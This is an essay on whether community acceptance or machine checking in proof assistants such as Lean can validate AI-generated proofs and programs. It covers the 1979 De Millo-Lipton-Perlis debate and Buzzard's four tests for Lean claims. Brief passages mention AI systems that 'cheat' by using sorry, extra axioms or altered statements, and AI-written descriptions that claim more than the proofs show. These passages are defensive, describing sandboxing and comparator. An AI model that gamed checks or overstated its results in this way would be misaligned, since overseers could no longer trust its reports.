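# Whether human acceptance can validate AI-generated proofs and programs at scale

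## What it means to validate a proof or a program

Validating a mathematical proof or a computer program means obtaining good reason to rely on it. Mathematicians have mostly done this by reading one another's arguments, questioning them, teaching them and using them in their own work, until the community treats the result as established. Programmers have tested their programs and read one another's code. Since the late 1960s, a computer has also been able to check every step of an argument if someone writes it in a formal logical language. People have long disputed which method gives better reason for trust, and the dispute has become a practical one because AI systems now write proofs and programs faster than people can read them.

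### Basic terms

Most proofs are informal proofs, which are arguments written in ordinary mathematical prose for human readers. For instance, the sum of two even numbers is even because the numbers can be written as 2a and 2b, and 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). Such an argument can be rigorous even though the writer leaves out whatever a competent reader can supply, such as the distributive law that justifies factoring out the 2.

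A formal proof states every step in full so that a program can check it. For the even-number argument, this means declaring what kind of numbers a and b are, replacing "even" with its definition, supplying a + b as the number whose double is the sum, and justifying the rearrangement from named laws. People write and check formal proofs with software called a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle or HOL Light. If a mathematician skips a step that Lean cannot fill in, Lean shows an error message at that point. A small component called the kernel does the final check. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that the kernel must check every proof before Lean's users consider it valid. An AI system may arrive at a Lean proof by any method, including guesswork, but the proof counts only if the kernel accepts it.

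Lean's users usually build on Mathlib, a shared library whose contributions people review, rather than starting from bare axioms. Mathlib holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). People used to translate informal proofs into formal ones by hand, which was slow. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years to formalize. AI systems can now do this translation, which is called autoformalization.

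Refereeing is the review of a paper by experts whom a journal or conference chooses before publication. When Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, questions from one referee, Nick Katz, exposed a gap that Wiles and Richard Taylor needed a year to repair. Acceptance is broader than refereeing. A competent community comes to judge a result correct by reading, questioning, teaching and reusing it. A proof can have one without the other. Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture, a claim about whole numbers, ran to more than 500 pages. Nearly all mathematicians found it impossible to make sense of, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Mathematical Proof Is a Social Compact* (2023). It passed refereeing, and the journal of Mochizuki's own institute published it in 2021, but the community has not accepted it. Grigori Perelman never sent his proof of the Poincaré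 conjecture to any journal, and mathematicians accepted it after others had written out the details. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a history of how mathematicians have accepted proofs, discusses these cases together.

A program, such as one that compresses files, can be checked by testing, code review or formal verification. Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones, for example by compressing and decompressing a thousand files to see whether the originals come back. In code review, another developer reads a change before the team adopts it and may notice, for example, that the new version crashes on an empty file. A specification states precisely what the program must do, such as always returning the original when it decompresses a compressed file. Formal verification means proving, by machine-checked steps,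 that the program meets its specification.

In his talk *Lean*, Leonardo de Moura (2026), who created the proof assistant of that name, described how a general-purpose AI system converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean, passed the test suite, and then proved the new version correct "for every possible input". The theorem he displays covers every compression level, but only inputs smaller than 1024³ bytes, about a gigabyte. That is still far more than testing can cover, because tests check only the inputs somebody tried. Adam Marblestone, a board member of the organisation that develops Lean, points in Asterisk to a larger system, seL4, an operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs of its key properties.

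### Four questions inside "is it right?"

The question of whether a proof is right can mean several things, and a proof can do well on one and badly on another.

**Does the conclusion follow from the premises?** Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist and amateur mathematician, describes a failed proof that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. One step needed certain expressions never to take a square value, but the manuscript established only that they were not squares of polynomials. That is not enough, because t² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, yet at t = 0 it equals 1, a square number. Fukui found the gap only when writing the argument in Lean, where the missing claim had to be stated as a separate hypothesis. A kernel checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises. For a program, the corresponding question is whether the code meets its specification.

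A formal statement can differ from what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, contains a small example. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no two *n*th powers of positive whole numbers add up to a third when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard writes this in Lean for all natural numbers, and the text compiles. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake would do little damage, since a sound checker will accept no proof of a false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is worse, because the checker will then accept a valid proof of something nobody wanted to know. Program specifications carry the same risk. If a specification requires only that decompressing a compressed file return the original, a "compressor" and "decompressor" that leave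 every file unchanged will satisfy it. Anyone who also wants smaller files has to specify that or test for it.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. He had worked with Anthropic's model Claude, and the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. Lean's maintainers and users certified it within a day. Fukui observes that nobody had by then written the argument out for human readers. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians therefore knew that the hypothesis was true but could not yet explain why.

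How much that matters depends on what one wants proofs for. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, retell a thought experiment in which the philosopher Yehuda Rav imagines an oracle that rules correctly on every mathematical proposition. Rav thought such an oracle would doom mathematics, because the search for proofs produces new methods and concepts. Programmers have a similar, more practical worry, since someone has to understand a program well enough to change it later.

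Validating a proof or a program includes asking whether it is worth having. Alex Kontorovich, who has edited a mathematics journal, says that editors ask both whether the mathematics is correct and whether it is interesting, and that Lean has no bearing on whether it is interesting. Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, as he remarks in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, but no journal would publish that result. Likewise, a flawless program may do a job that nobody needs done.

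For most of the history of mathematics, there was little reason to separate these questions, because the same few readers answered all of them together. Machine checking separates them, and some arguments that seem to challenge it concern only the last two. Weatherall and Wolfson, for instance, argue that being formalizable is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have "epistemic value", meaning fitness for the roles that proofs play in mathematical practice. They may well be right, but they also grant that informal proofs which mathematicians rightly judge correct can generally be made formal, so their thesis gives no reason to doubt a kernel's check of whether a conclusion follows.

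### Two claims about acceptance

People who trust the community's judgment make two different claims about it. The *evidential claim* is that acceptance is good evidence of correctness: if many competent people have studied an argument and built on it without finding problems, it is probably sound. *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (2014) gives an account of this kind, in which discussion among experts convinces mathematicians that a theorem holds, much the same in Plato's Academy as in a modern department. In the 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the topologist William Thurston judged the flow of ideas and the social standard of validity "much more reliable than formal documents".

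Thurston's example of Wiles's proof is evidence both for and against the reliability of expert acceptance. Experts came to believe the proof because of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details. They were right that the approach would work, but the version they first believed had a gap.

The *constitutive claim* is that an argument is not a proof until people have accepted it. Yuri Manin, quoted in the MacTutor history of mathematics archive, said that a proof "only becomes a proof after the social act of" accepting it as one. In *What is a proof, really?*, Devlin (2014) describes proofs as stories that convince suitably qualified people, and concludes that whether an argument is a proof depends as much on the intended reader as on the writer.

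The view that an argument becomes a proof through acceptance is a claim about what a proof is, so no error rate could refute it. But in 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours suffice for any map, and eleven years passed before Percy Heawood found the fatal flaw. If acceptance were enough, Kempe's argument would have been a proof for those eleven years and then stopped being one. A defender can reply that acceptance is necessary but not sufficient, which seems the more sensible reading. But then something besides acceptance has to make the argument sound, and we still need a way to check whether it is.

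Suppose that a checker never erred and that everybody agreed on the formal statement. Human acceptance would then add nothing to what anyone knew about correctness. The evidential claim would lose most of its practical interest, but the constitutive claim would be unaffected.

Much of the dispute comes from conflating the evidential and constitutive views. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) already do so in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, the founding text of the community side. They write that proofs raise confidence only after the community has examined them, which is evidential, and also that a proof "is a message" and "by itself is nothing", which is closer to constitutive. DeMillo and Lipton returned to the subject in autumn 2026 with *The Industrialization of Noise*, which asserts that an unreadable machine artifact "fails to function as a proof at all". They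 also object that AI-written definitions may misstate the problem and that the checking software may contain bugs, but better definitions and software could address these concerns about reliability. Finally, they assume for the sake of argument that everything checks out and ask what use an unreadable proof would be, but the answer doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

A proof can still need review after a proof assistant's kernel accepts it, which enthusiasts for machine checking can overlook. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) lists verifying a result, communicating it clearly and having the community digest and accept it as separate goals, any of which can fail while the others succeed. He would call a proof that no human can explain "incomplete", even after formal verification, and would not publish it. This standard concerns publication and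 does not imply doubt that the theorem is true.

The evidential claim is the one that matters to someone who only needs to rely on a result, such as an engineer using a formula or a mathematician citing a lemma. The constitutive claim matters more to people deciding what mathematics is for.

### Why the question is pressing now

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers at once. A month earlier, Anthropic had announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Hales reports that Anthropic's system wrote 13 million lines of Lean code for the proof in 11 days. A person reading one line a second, day and night, would need five months to read them all.

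There are broadly three positions on what to do about this. Defenders of community acceptance, following De Millo and colleagues, hold that a result earns trust through human scrutiny and use, and that a machine check cannot replace either. Defenders of formal proof reply that a machine check against an agreed statement gives better reason for trust than any amount of reading. A third group would have machines check the steps and people take responsibility for the statement and, later, the explanation. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) followed this third approach. It certified the statement and the proof separately and left mathematicians to explain the new ideas.

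These camps disagree partly about values, above all about whether a proof that nobody has read deserves acceptance. More of their disagreement is open to evidence. They differ on how many errors human reviewers catch, how far anyone should trust the checking software, how often a formal statement differs from what its readers think it means, and whether formal verification works for real programs, whose requirements are rarely as clearly defined as those of a theorem. Even a method that does well on all these counts must keep up with the volume of AI-generated proofs and programs.

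## The case for acceptance by a community

Since the late 1960s, some computer scientists had hoped to prove programs correct through long chains of logical steps connecting a program's text to its specification, and a few groups were trying to build software to produce such chains. In a 1979 paper, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that this research programme was "bound to fail". They said mathematicians come to trust a theorem by discussing its proof, reworking it and using it, rather than through chains of this kind, and they thought nobody could do the same with a program verification.

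### The argument of 1979

The argument starts from how unreliable published proofs are. Stanislaw Ulam had estimated that mathematicians published 200,000 theorems a year. Later work contradicted some of these, and most attracted no attention. De Millo and colleagues describe two teams of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same object. The teams exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese team reconsidered its proof because a third team had reached the American result with a different proof, although nobody had found the faulty step.

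On this view, a proof is a message that must pass a series of filters. A mathematician first explains it to colleagues at a blackboard. If they find it believable, the mathematician circulates a draft, referees read it, a journal prints it, and a wider audience decides whether to believe it. Those who believe it restate it in their own terms, which often yields new proofs. By 1979 mathematicians had more than fifty proofs of quadratic reciprocity, a law about the remainders that square numbers leave. Others generalise the theorem, use it in larger proofs, or apply its method in another field. When Paul Cohen used a technique called forcing in set theory in 1964, hardly anyone understood it. It became routine for graduate students after others reinterpreted it algebraically and connected it with familiar ideas.

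This is a good explanation of why acceptance is evidence of correctness. Someone who restates an argument has to rebuild it and may notice a missing step, and a false lemma that many people use will probably produce a contradiction somewhere. But the process only works on results that people want to hear about. De Millo and colleagues accept this limit and call simplicity the first filter, because nobody can attend to 200,000 candidates.

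Program verifications would never pass that filter. Verifying even a tiny program could take dozens of pages, and the paper prints an excerpt from one verification, for a fast Fourier transform (a standard signal-processing routine), to show how unpleasant it is to read. Nobody would explain a verification to a colleague or borrow an idea from it, so it could not gain credibility gradually as a theorem does. People would have to believe it "blindly, as a pure act of faith", or not at all.

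Specifications added to the difficulty. A specification starts out as an informal idea of what people want from a program, and no formal proof covers the step from that idea to a precise statement. The statement may also be enormous. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, involved more than 3,000 pay rates. It also keeps changing, because when a program fails during development, programmers alter either the program or the specification to make the two match. De Millo and colleagues point out that the two are then no longer independent, so a proof that they agree is worth less than it appears.

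Advocates of verification answered with what the paper calls the scaling-up argument. Researchers could already verify small algorithms, such as one for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and people did read those proofs. Large systems consist of small algorithms, so the verification of a large system would be the sum of many small, readable ones. De Millo and colleagues accept the point about small algorithms, but they see no reason to think that a big verification could be assembled from small ones, or that a verification would carry over to a program "only one single line different from the original". By one estimate they cite, more than half the code in a production system consists of user interfaces and error messages, which have no tidy specification. Changing a single line can also wreck a program in ways nobody predicts.

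De Millo and colleagues thought a fully automatic verifier was out of the question, but they also considered what would happen if one existed. In their example, a programmer submits 300 lines and gets back a 20,000-line verification with the message "VERIFIED". The programmer still doesn't know how the program behaves outside its stated limits, and may have removed safeguards because the program seemed certain to work. The designers of Euclid, a language meant for verified programs, had made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they believed verified programs should not have any. De Millo and colleagues recommended that programmers aim for reliability instead of perfection, as engineers do, and build general components that many people would examine and reuse.

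The evidence for all this was thin. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh, *Feedback on De Millo et al Paper*, observe that the argument rests informally on the writers' own experience of mathematics and verification, with one short example to show the lack of simplicity. Some of the paper's claims are forecasts that later experience could overturn, such as the claim that nobody would ever verify a large working system. Another is the principle that a verification is worthless unless people can read, understand and refine it. No number of successful verifications would refute that principle, but the paper hardly argues for it. It shows that mathematicians gain confidence by reading and reuse, which does not rule out other ways of gaining it.

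### Replies at the time

*Communications of the ACM*, which had published the paper, printed eleven letters about it that November under the heading *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Nine broadly supported the paper. The most informative came from Richard Hill, who worked on statistical software and could not recall one case in which a correctness proof would have helped. Hill thought that testing could find serious coding errors, and that the expensive mistakes lay in specifications that did not match what users needed. He cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations in which emergency fixes and routine debugging took only 17 percent of the time spent on maintenance and enhancement, while improvements for users, documentation and efficiency took 60 percent. These figures support the point about changing requirements, but they don't show that verification fails where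 requirements are stable.

Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist then at SRI International, argued against letting a community decide by "a general election" whether a theorem was correct. He compared programmers who relied on testing to geometers before Euclid, who could only test a theorem on some diagrams. In his view, a program without a demonstration of why it works is a conjecture. The paper held that mathematicians must convince one another that their theorems are correct. Lamport replied that programmers should have to do the same for the programs they publish, and that test cases would not satisfy mathematicians.

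The election remark is a little unfair to the paper, which did not propose voting on theorems. But Lamport had identified something it left out. The paper took the social standards of mathematics as a model for programming, and those standards include a demand for proof. When the community accepts a theorem, it accepts an argument. In his letter, Lamport asked for demonstrations that would convince people, but he didn't require them to be written in formal logic.

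W. D. Maurer, who taught computer science at George Washington University, replied point by point. His best answer concerned scale. If a program calls a subroutine to sort a list, the proof of the main program relies only on the subroutine's specification, which says that it returns any list in order. If a programmer later rewrites the subroutine to make it faster, someone must prove that the new version meets the specification, but the main program's proof still holds. A program with *n* subroutines therefore needs *n* + 1 separate verifications, and a small change leaves most of them untouched. Maurer admitted that some language features complicated this, and that the work was still "hideously expensive". He offered to verify a two-page check-writing program for about $10,000.

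Maurer also questioned whether anyone needs to read a verification. Programmers once translated their programs into machine language by hand. When compilers took over that work, nobody read the long code they produced, and people learned to trust the compiler. Maurer hoped that verifiers would earn trust in the same way. This bears on the principle that an unread verification is worthless, because people constantly rely on compiled code, which is also unreadable.

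De Millo, Lipton and Perlis answered that social processes do work on algorithms, but that Lamport and Maurer had confused algorithms with programs. Maurer had described driving away from a colleague's office, suddenly seeing why a short sorting program must always stop, and rushing back to explain. The three thought this story proved their point, since a compact, interesting program had kept him thinking in a way that a report writer buried in an accounting package would not have. They repeated that programs lack continuity, but did not address the argument about subroutines. They also said there was no objective evidence that proving programs worked as well as testing them, and neither of the 1979 letters contained any.

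The exchange therefore left open one question of fact and one of principle. The question of fact is whether people can verify large programs that do useful work, and decades of later experience bear on it, including the verification of the seL4 operating-system kernel. On the question of principle, Maurer's analogy seems to deserve a fuller answer than it got.

### Lipton's later remarks

Harvard computer scientist Harry Lewis later chose the paper for a collection of 46 classics of the field. A colleague told him to leave it out because it showed "such polemical overreach". Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, admitted to mixed feelings about the paper and asked readers, "Did we miss the point years ago?" He still thought it had made good points. As he now put them, a proof should explain why something is true as well as show that it is, and somebody has to establish that a specification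 is correct.

Lipton's main example was sphere packing. Hales had produced a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture because reviewers would not call the original proof certain. Maryna Viazovska's proof for eight dimensions convinced several experts within days, and within a week she and four others had adapted it to twenty-four dimensions. Lipton saw no need to check its correctness formally. He is right that Viazovska's proof did more for mathematics in its first week than a certificate could have. But her proof was unusually clear, and community scrutiny works best on clear proofs. Formal checking was most useful for the Kepler proof, whose correctness reviewers had been unable to settle by reading it. People later formalised the eight-dimensional proof too, and in March 2026 Math Inc. used AI to formalise the one for twenty-four dimensions, as Hales recounts.

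Lipton returned to the paper in *Discussion About Proving—Again* (2022) and reduced its argument to two claims: the correctness of real systems is "very complex, very case based", and the proof methods of mathematics do not suit huge statements of that kind. He asked whether there should be some middle ground. This position is much more modest than the 1979 one. It treats verification as difficult and poorly suited to its task, problems that better tools might fix, and it does not mention the social process.

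### The restatement of 2026

OpenAI released its 722 papers on 6 October 2026, and the following month DeMillo and Lipton called the release "industrial pollution of the mathematical ecosystem". (Perlis had died in 1990.) They reported that OpenAI claimed full or partial solutions to 372 open problems and machine verification for 162 of the papers. Their argument has three parts, which they call Specification, Regress and Utility.

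Specification concerns whether a machine has proved what people wanted to know. DeMillo and Lipton illustrate this with Euler's formula for solids with flat faces: vertices minus edges plus faces equals 2. The formula holds for a cube, which has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces. It fails for a solid shaped like a picture frame, which gives 0, and for a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside, which gives 4. Euler had not excluded such shapes because he lacked the concepts to describe them, which did not yet exist, and mathematicians took about a century to settle on a suitable definition. An AI system that writes its own definitions may likewise prove a theorem about the wrong objects.

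The danger is real, and DeMillo soon had a new example. The website Left to Solve lists 45,232 open problems and invites people to set AI agents to work on them. Press reports on 1 December credited it with 2,616 solutions. On his blog, in Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026), DeMillo replied that thousands of machine-accepted submissions still needed adjudication and that many had turned out to address the wrong questions. But human readers made the same kind of mistake with Euler's formula. The remedy in both cases is for someone to examine the definitions, which takes far less reading than the proof does.

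DeMillo and Lipton also repeat a forecast from 1979. They write that formal provers "will always report *FAILED*" on truly interesting theorems, because the definitions will never stop needing refinement. The forecast was already false when their paper appeared. Lean had accepted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis a few days before DeMillo announced the paper on his blog.

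They ask under "Regress" who checks the checker. They say that anyone who accepts a machine-verified paper must trust the AI model's reasoning, its translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel. They cite a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who showed that reading a program's code cannot establish that it is safe, because the tools that compile the code may be corrupt. They add that a single false lemma in a shared library would let people "prove" anything and would undermine every result built on it.

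This list is wrong to include the model's reasoning, which nobody has to trust because the kernel checks the proof. The other items do need trust, and researchers found faults in Lean's checking software in 2026. DeMillo and Lipton take the phrase "summer of Lean soundness bugs" from a post on Terence Tao's blog. They attribute the post to Tao, but according to its opening note, Hales wrote it as a guest.

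They also treat OpenAI's withdrawal of several papers as a sign that the automated pipeline is fragile. The pipeline is fragile, but the withdrawal does not count against formal checking. Xena reports that about 45 percent of the 722 papers came with some Lean code, and that the three papers retracted for a sign error had none. Those three were informal proofs, and a kernel would normally catch a sign error.

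DeMillo and Lipton see no use in a proof that nobody can read, even if the specification is perfect and the software has no faults. In their view, proofs are useful because they teach people techniques they can apply elsewhere. If a graduate student cannot get a new way of thinking from a manuscript, they say, its utility is "effectively zero".

The 1979 paper itself suggests why that is too strong. It describes engineers who put numbers into a theorem's formula and mathematicians who use a theorem as a lemma, neither of which requires reading the proof. Many theorems begin "if the Riemann Hypothesis is true", and a reliable proof of the hypothesis would establish all their conclusions at once. DeMillo and Lipton reply, correctly, that such theorems were valid whether or not the hypothesis held, but someone who wants to use their conclusions needs to know that it holds.

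Proofs that are hard to read can also become readable. In an October 2026 post, theHigherGeometer (2026) relayed a commentator's view that most or all of OpenAI's papers were hard to read, even for experts. The commentator expected people to understand and rewrite them in time, and said Claude had already produced a better-written version of one on request. Filippo Nuccio, who helps maintain Mathlib, goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026), arguing that people who formalise mathematics understand it better and that what they produce consists of that understanding. He draws on six years of formalising mathematics himself, so it is less clear how far his argument applies to Lean code that an AI system wrote and nobody has studied.

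### From doubtful evidence to no proof at all

DeMillo and Lipton say early in the paper that an unreadable machine artifact "fails to function as a proof at all". They are discussing Tao's warning that undigested machine solutions discourage people from looking for more illuminating ones. Tao still counts these as solutions, but DeMillo and Lipton refuse to call them proofs, which moves them from the evidential claim to the constitutive one. They then treat all three heads as grounds for the same verdict, although only Specification and Regress give any reason to doubt a theorem.

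The constitutive claim implies little about correctness, as the Riemann Hypothesis shows. As Madhavapeddy (2026) remarked that week in *Was software just always too complex for humans?*, people had certified an argument that no human yet understood. A mathematician can decline to call that a proof, but one who would also no longer spend a year searching for a counterexample has accepted the machine check as evidence. DeMillo and Lipton come close to saying this in their conclusion, which lists Lean verifications, alongside public examination and later applications, among the "different grounds for rational inference". That concession is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with their description of a machine-checked result as a "dogmatic assertion".

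### The AMS test

At the end of the paper, DeMillo and Lipton invite AI developers to choose one theorem, submit an abstract for a short contributed talk at an American Mathematical Society (AMS) meeting, and send someone who can explain the result, defend its formal definitions and answer questions from the floor. They write, "One genuinely interesting result will do." The AMS accepts all reasonable abstracts for these talks, and acceptance does not certify that a result is correct. A company that presented nonsense would damage its reputation, a risk it avoids when it posts hundreds of files on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

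This is a fair test of whether anyone at the company understands the result, and it is easy to run. It also makes the producer responsible for explaining the result, as it should. Questions about definitions might well reveal that a theorem is about the wrong objects. But it is a poor test of correctness. The 1979 paper mentions that G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood presented their first joint result to the London Mathematical Society in June 1911 and never published it, because they later found that the proof was wrong. A correct proof could just as well fail the test if the speaker could not explain its 17 million lines of Lean. The meetings also could not handle 372 solved problems at once, let alone the thousands that a site like Left to Solve collects.

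### What scarce attention shows

DeMillo and Lipton build much of their case on the fact that machines can now write proofs at almost no cost while human attention stays limited. In Number 10's *AI Proof Automation* (2026), DeMillo says the flood of unreadable manuscripts has turned a debate about knowledge into "an acute engineering problem". The argument can be set out as follows:

1. A result deserves trust only after a community has read, questioned and used it.
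2. A community can do this for only a small share of what AI systems produce.
3. Most of what AI systems produce therefore does not deserve trust.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the scarcity of readers supports only the second premise, that acceptance cannot cover everything. The rest is unvalidated only if nothing but acceptance can validate a proof or program, as the first premise claims, and no fact about the supply of readers can establish that.

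The first premise also implies more than its defenders want. In 1979 they said that sizable groups came to understand and believe only a tiny fraction of the 200,000 theorems published each year. If only acceptance by a community can validate a result, most of the human literature was unvalidated long before AI systems wrote any of it. Some mathematicians might accept that. But anyone who thinks an obscure, carefully refereed theorem deserves some trust already grants that full acceptance isn't necessary, and must then explain why a machine check should count for nothing.

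The premise looks even weaker for software. Programmers have long relied on the social processes that the 1979 paper recommended, and Madhavapeddy observes that decades of human-written code are now turning out to be full of bugs. This is a practitioner's impression, not a measured error rate, but it is a reminder that a program can be widely used for years without anyone examining it closely.

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician in Montréal, defends a milder version of the community view in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes claims that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", and says he does not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. This is a coherent standard for personal knowledge, but it also applies to a theorem he takes from a journal without working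 through the proof, so it does not favor acceptance by other people over verification by Lean.

DeMillo and Lipton are right to stress the consequences of scarce attention. Nobody owes a company a reading of its output. The absence of reported errors also becomes less informative as the volume grows, because it means little if no one has looked. But these are reasons to direct attention where it does the most good. In 1979 the choice was between reading each verification and believing it blindly. Maurer's compiler suggested another possibility, in which people scrutinise the checker instead of each proof, so that the same scrutiny serves every proof it checks.

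## The case for formal proof

Proof assistants work much as Maurer hoped verifiers would, with the kernel as the program that people scrutinise. Defenders of formal proof say this gives better reason for trust than reading does. Whether they are right depends on what the kernel does and what people must still check afterwards.

### How a kernel checks a proof

Mathematicians rarely write out every logical step in Lean. They write short commands called tactics, which amount to instructions such as "simplify this" or "finish this by arithmetic", and Lean expands them into a complete argument in its core language. The kernel checks only the expanded argument, so bugs in tactics do not threaten the soundness of the system, according to the Lean Language Reference, the official manual. A faulty tactic may produce a bad argument, but the kernel will reject it. The author of the tactics, whether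 a professor, a student or an AI system, need not be trustworthy either.

De Moura (2026), in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, uses a small example, which begins with a definition:

`def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1`

In words, a natural number n is odd if there is some k for which n = 2k + 1. The theorem is `odd n → odd (n * n)`, meaning that if n is odd, so is its square. On paper the proof takes one line. If n = 2k + 1, then

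n² = (2k + 1)² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1,

which has the required form, with 2k² + 2k in the place of k.

The Lean proof consists of four commands. The first splits the assumption into the number k and the equation n = 2k + 1, and names both. The second substitutes 2k + 1 for n and replaces "odd" with its definition, which leaves the task of finding a number m for which (2k + 1)(2k + 1) = 2m + 1. The third supplies m = 2k² + 2k, and the last passes the equation to an automatic procedure for whole-number arithmetic.

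Lean builds a single long expression, called a proof term, from these commands, and the kernel receives only this term and the statement of the theorem. The term works like a function. It takes a number n and a pair consisting of a number k and a proof that n = 2k + 1. It returns another pair, consisting of the number 2k² + 2k and a proof that n·n = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1. The proof it returns consists of general laws of arithmetic, each applied to particular expressions.

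The kernel checks the term piece by piece. Wherever the term applies a law, the kernel computes the resulting statement for those expressions and compares it with the statement required at that point in the proof. For example, the distributive law applied to 2, 2k² and 2k yields 2(2k² + 2k) = 2·2k² + 2·2k. If the proof required 2(2k² + 2k) = 4k² + 2k instead, the comparison would fail. The kernel then compares what the whole term proves with the statement of the theorem, unfolding the definition of "odd" where necessary. If any comparison fails, the kernel rejects the proof. Programmers call this kind of comparison type checking, and compilers use it to catch a program that passes text to a function that takes a number. It works for proofs in Lean because a proposition is a type and a proof of it is a value of that type.

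De Moura also shows a failed proof that 3 is odd, which supplies k = 2 instead of k = 1. The term would then have to contain a proof that 3 = 2·2 + 1, or 3 = 5, so Lean rejects it immediately. The kernel does not search for the right k, just as it did not search for 2k² + 2k, so someone else has to find the proof.

Some proof assistants, such as Isabelle and HOL Light, don't build a proof term. Their kernel is a small set of functions corresponding to the rules of logic, and no other part of the program can create a theorem, so the kernel checks each step as it happens. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, calls stored proof objects a "dead weight", but they let someone else check the proof later with different software.

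### Buzzard's four tests

People who report that a proof "is checked in Lean" may mean less than they seem to. When OpenAI released its 722 papers, some readers were inclined to treat every paper with Lean code as definitely correct, while others thought Lean verification told them very little, because its kernel had contained a bug and AI systems cheat. Buzzard, writing on Xena, rejected both reactions. He thinks Lean code carries an important signal, but only after somebody has established four things:

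1. The Lean statement means the same as the statement in the paper.
2. The code compiles.
3. What the code proves is that statement.
4. The proof is valid and does not exploit a fault in the kernel.

People have to judge whether the formal statement is the right one. Lean's developers write in the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement." Buzzard says a human Lean expert can usually, but not always, settle this easily. The check is worth doing because in about 38 of the 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code, the code does not state the main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

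A computer can determine whether the code compiles, but it may need a lot of memory. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, and his own machine soon ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't make any claims about the work until he had seen it compile, and it lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had put the code in an isolated environment, called a sandbox, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files.

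Code can also compile without proving the theorem it displays. Lean lets users write `sorry` in place of a missing proof and declare new axioms. Its editor will show blue check marks beside a theorem even when an earlier result it depends on contains a `sorry`. One command exposes both problems by listing every axiom behind a theorem, and a normal proof uses at most three standard ones. Someone determined to cheat could also alter how Lean interprets the statement. The Lean Language Reference recommends a tool called comparator to guard against this. A person writes the statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, replays it through the kernel, and checks that the theorem it proves matches the one in the trusted file. The developers advise this for any proof that may be malicious, and they count AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed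 among these.

Machines can also do much of the work of detecting kernel faults, by running the same proof through kernels that different people wrote. One such fault, in Lean's kernel, let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026, as de Moura recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026).

Machines can run three of the four tests, but people still have to choose the tools and read the results. Buzzard noted in mid-November that for many of OpenAI's papers, nobody had yet run all the tests, though he had no reason to expect failures.

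Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports an audit of the 26 Lean files behind a website written by instances of an AI model. Six kernels accepted all 26. Two files no longer compiled under the newest release of Lean, and eight theorems now relied on an axiom that the site had told readers they avoided. AI agents also compared the site's statements with the files and found thirteen that claimed more than the files proved. Machines can therefore help check what statements mean, but someone still has to decide what a sentence was supposed to claim. The proofs held up much better than the descriptions of them, but this is weak evidence about Lean code in general because the site audited itself and its files do not use Mathlib.

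### What a check offers that a reader cannot

Hales writes that he cares about the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization." In his view, mathematics is valuable to non-mathematicians because it is reliable, and that reliability should be tested as strictly as possible.

Formal proofs can also be checked publicly. Anyone who has a Lean proof file can check it again without writing to the author or waiting for a journal, whereas a referee reads a paper privately, usually once, and reports a judgment that outsiders cannot inspect. Lean now has a single command that exports a project's proofs and runs them through the official kernel in a sandbox. In a stricter mode, it also runs four other kernels that come with Lean, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*.

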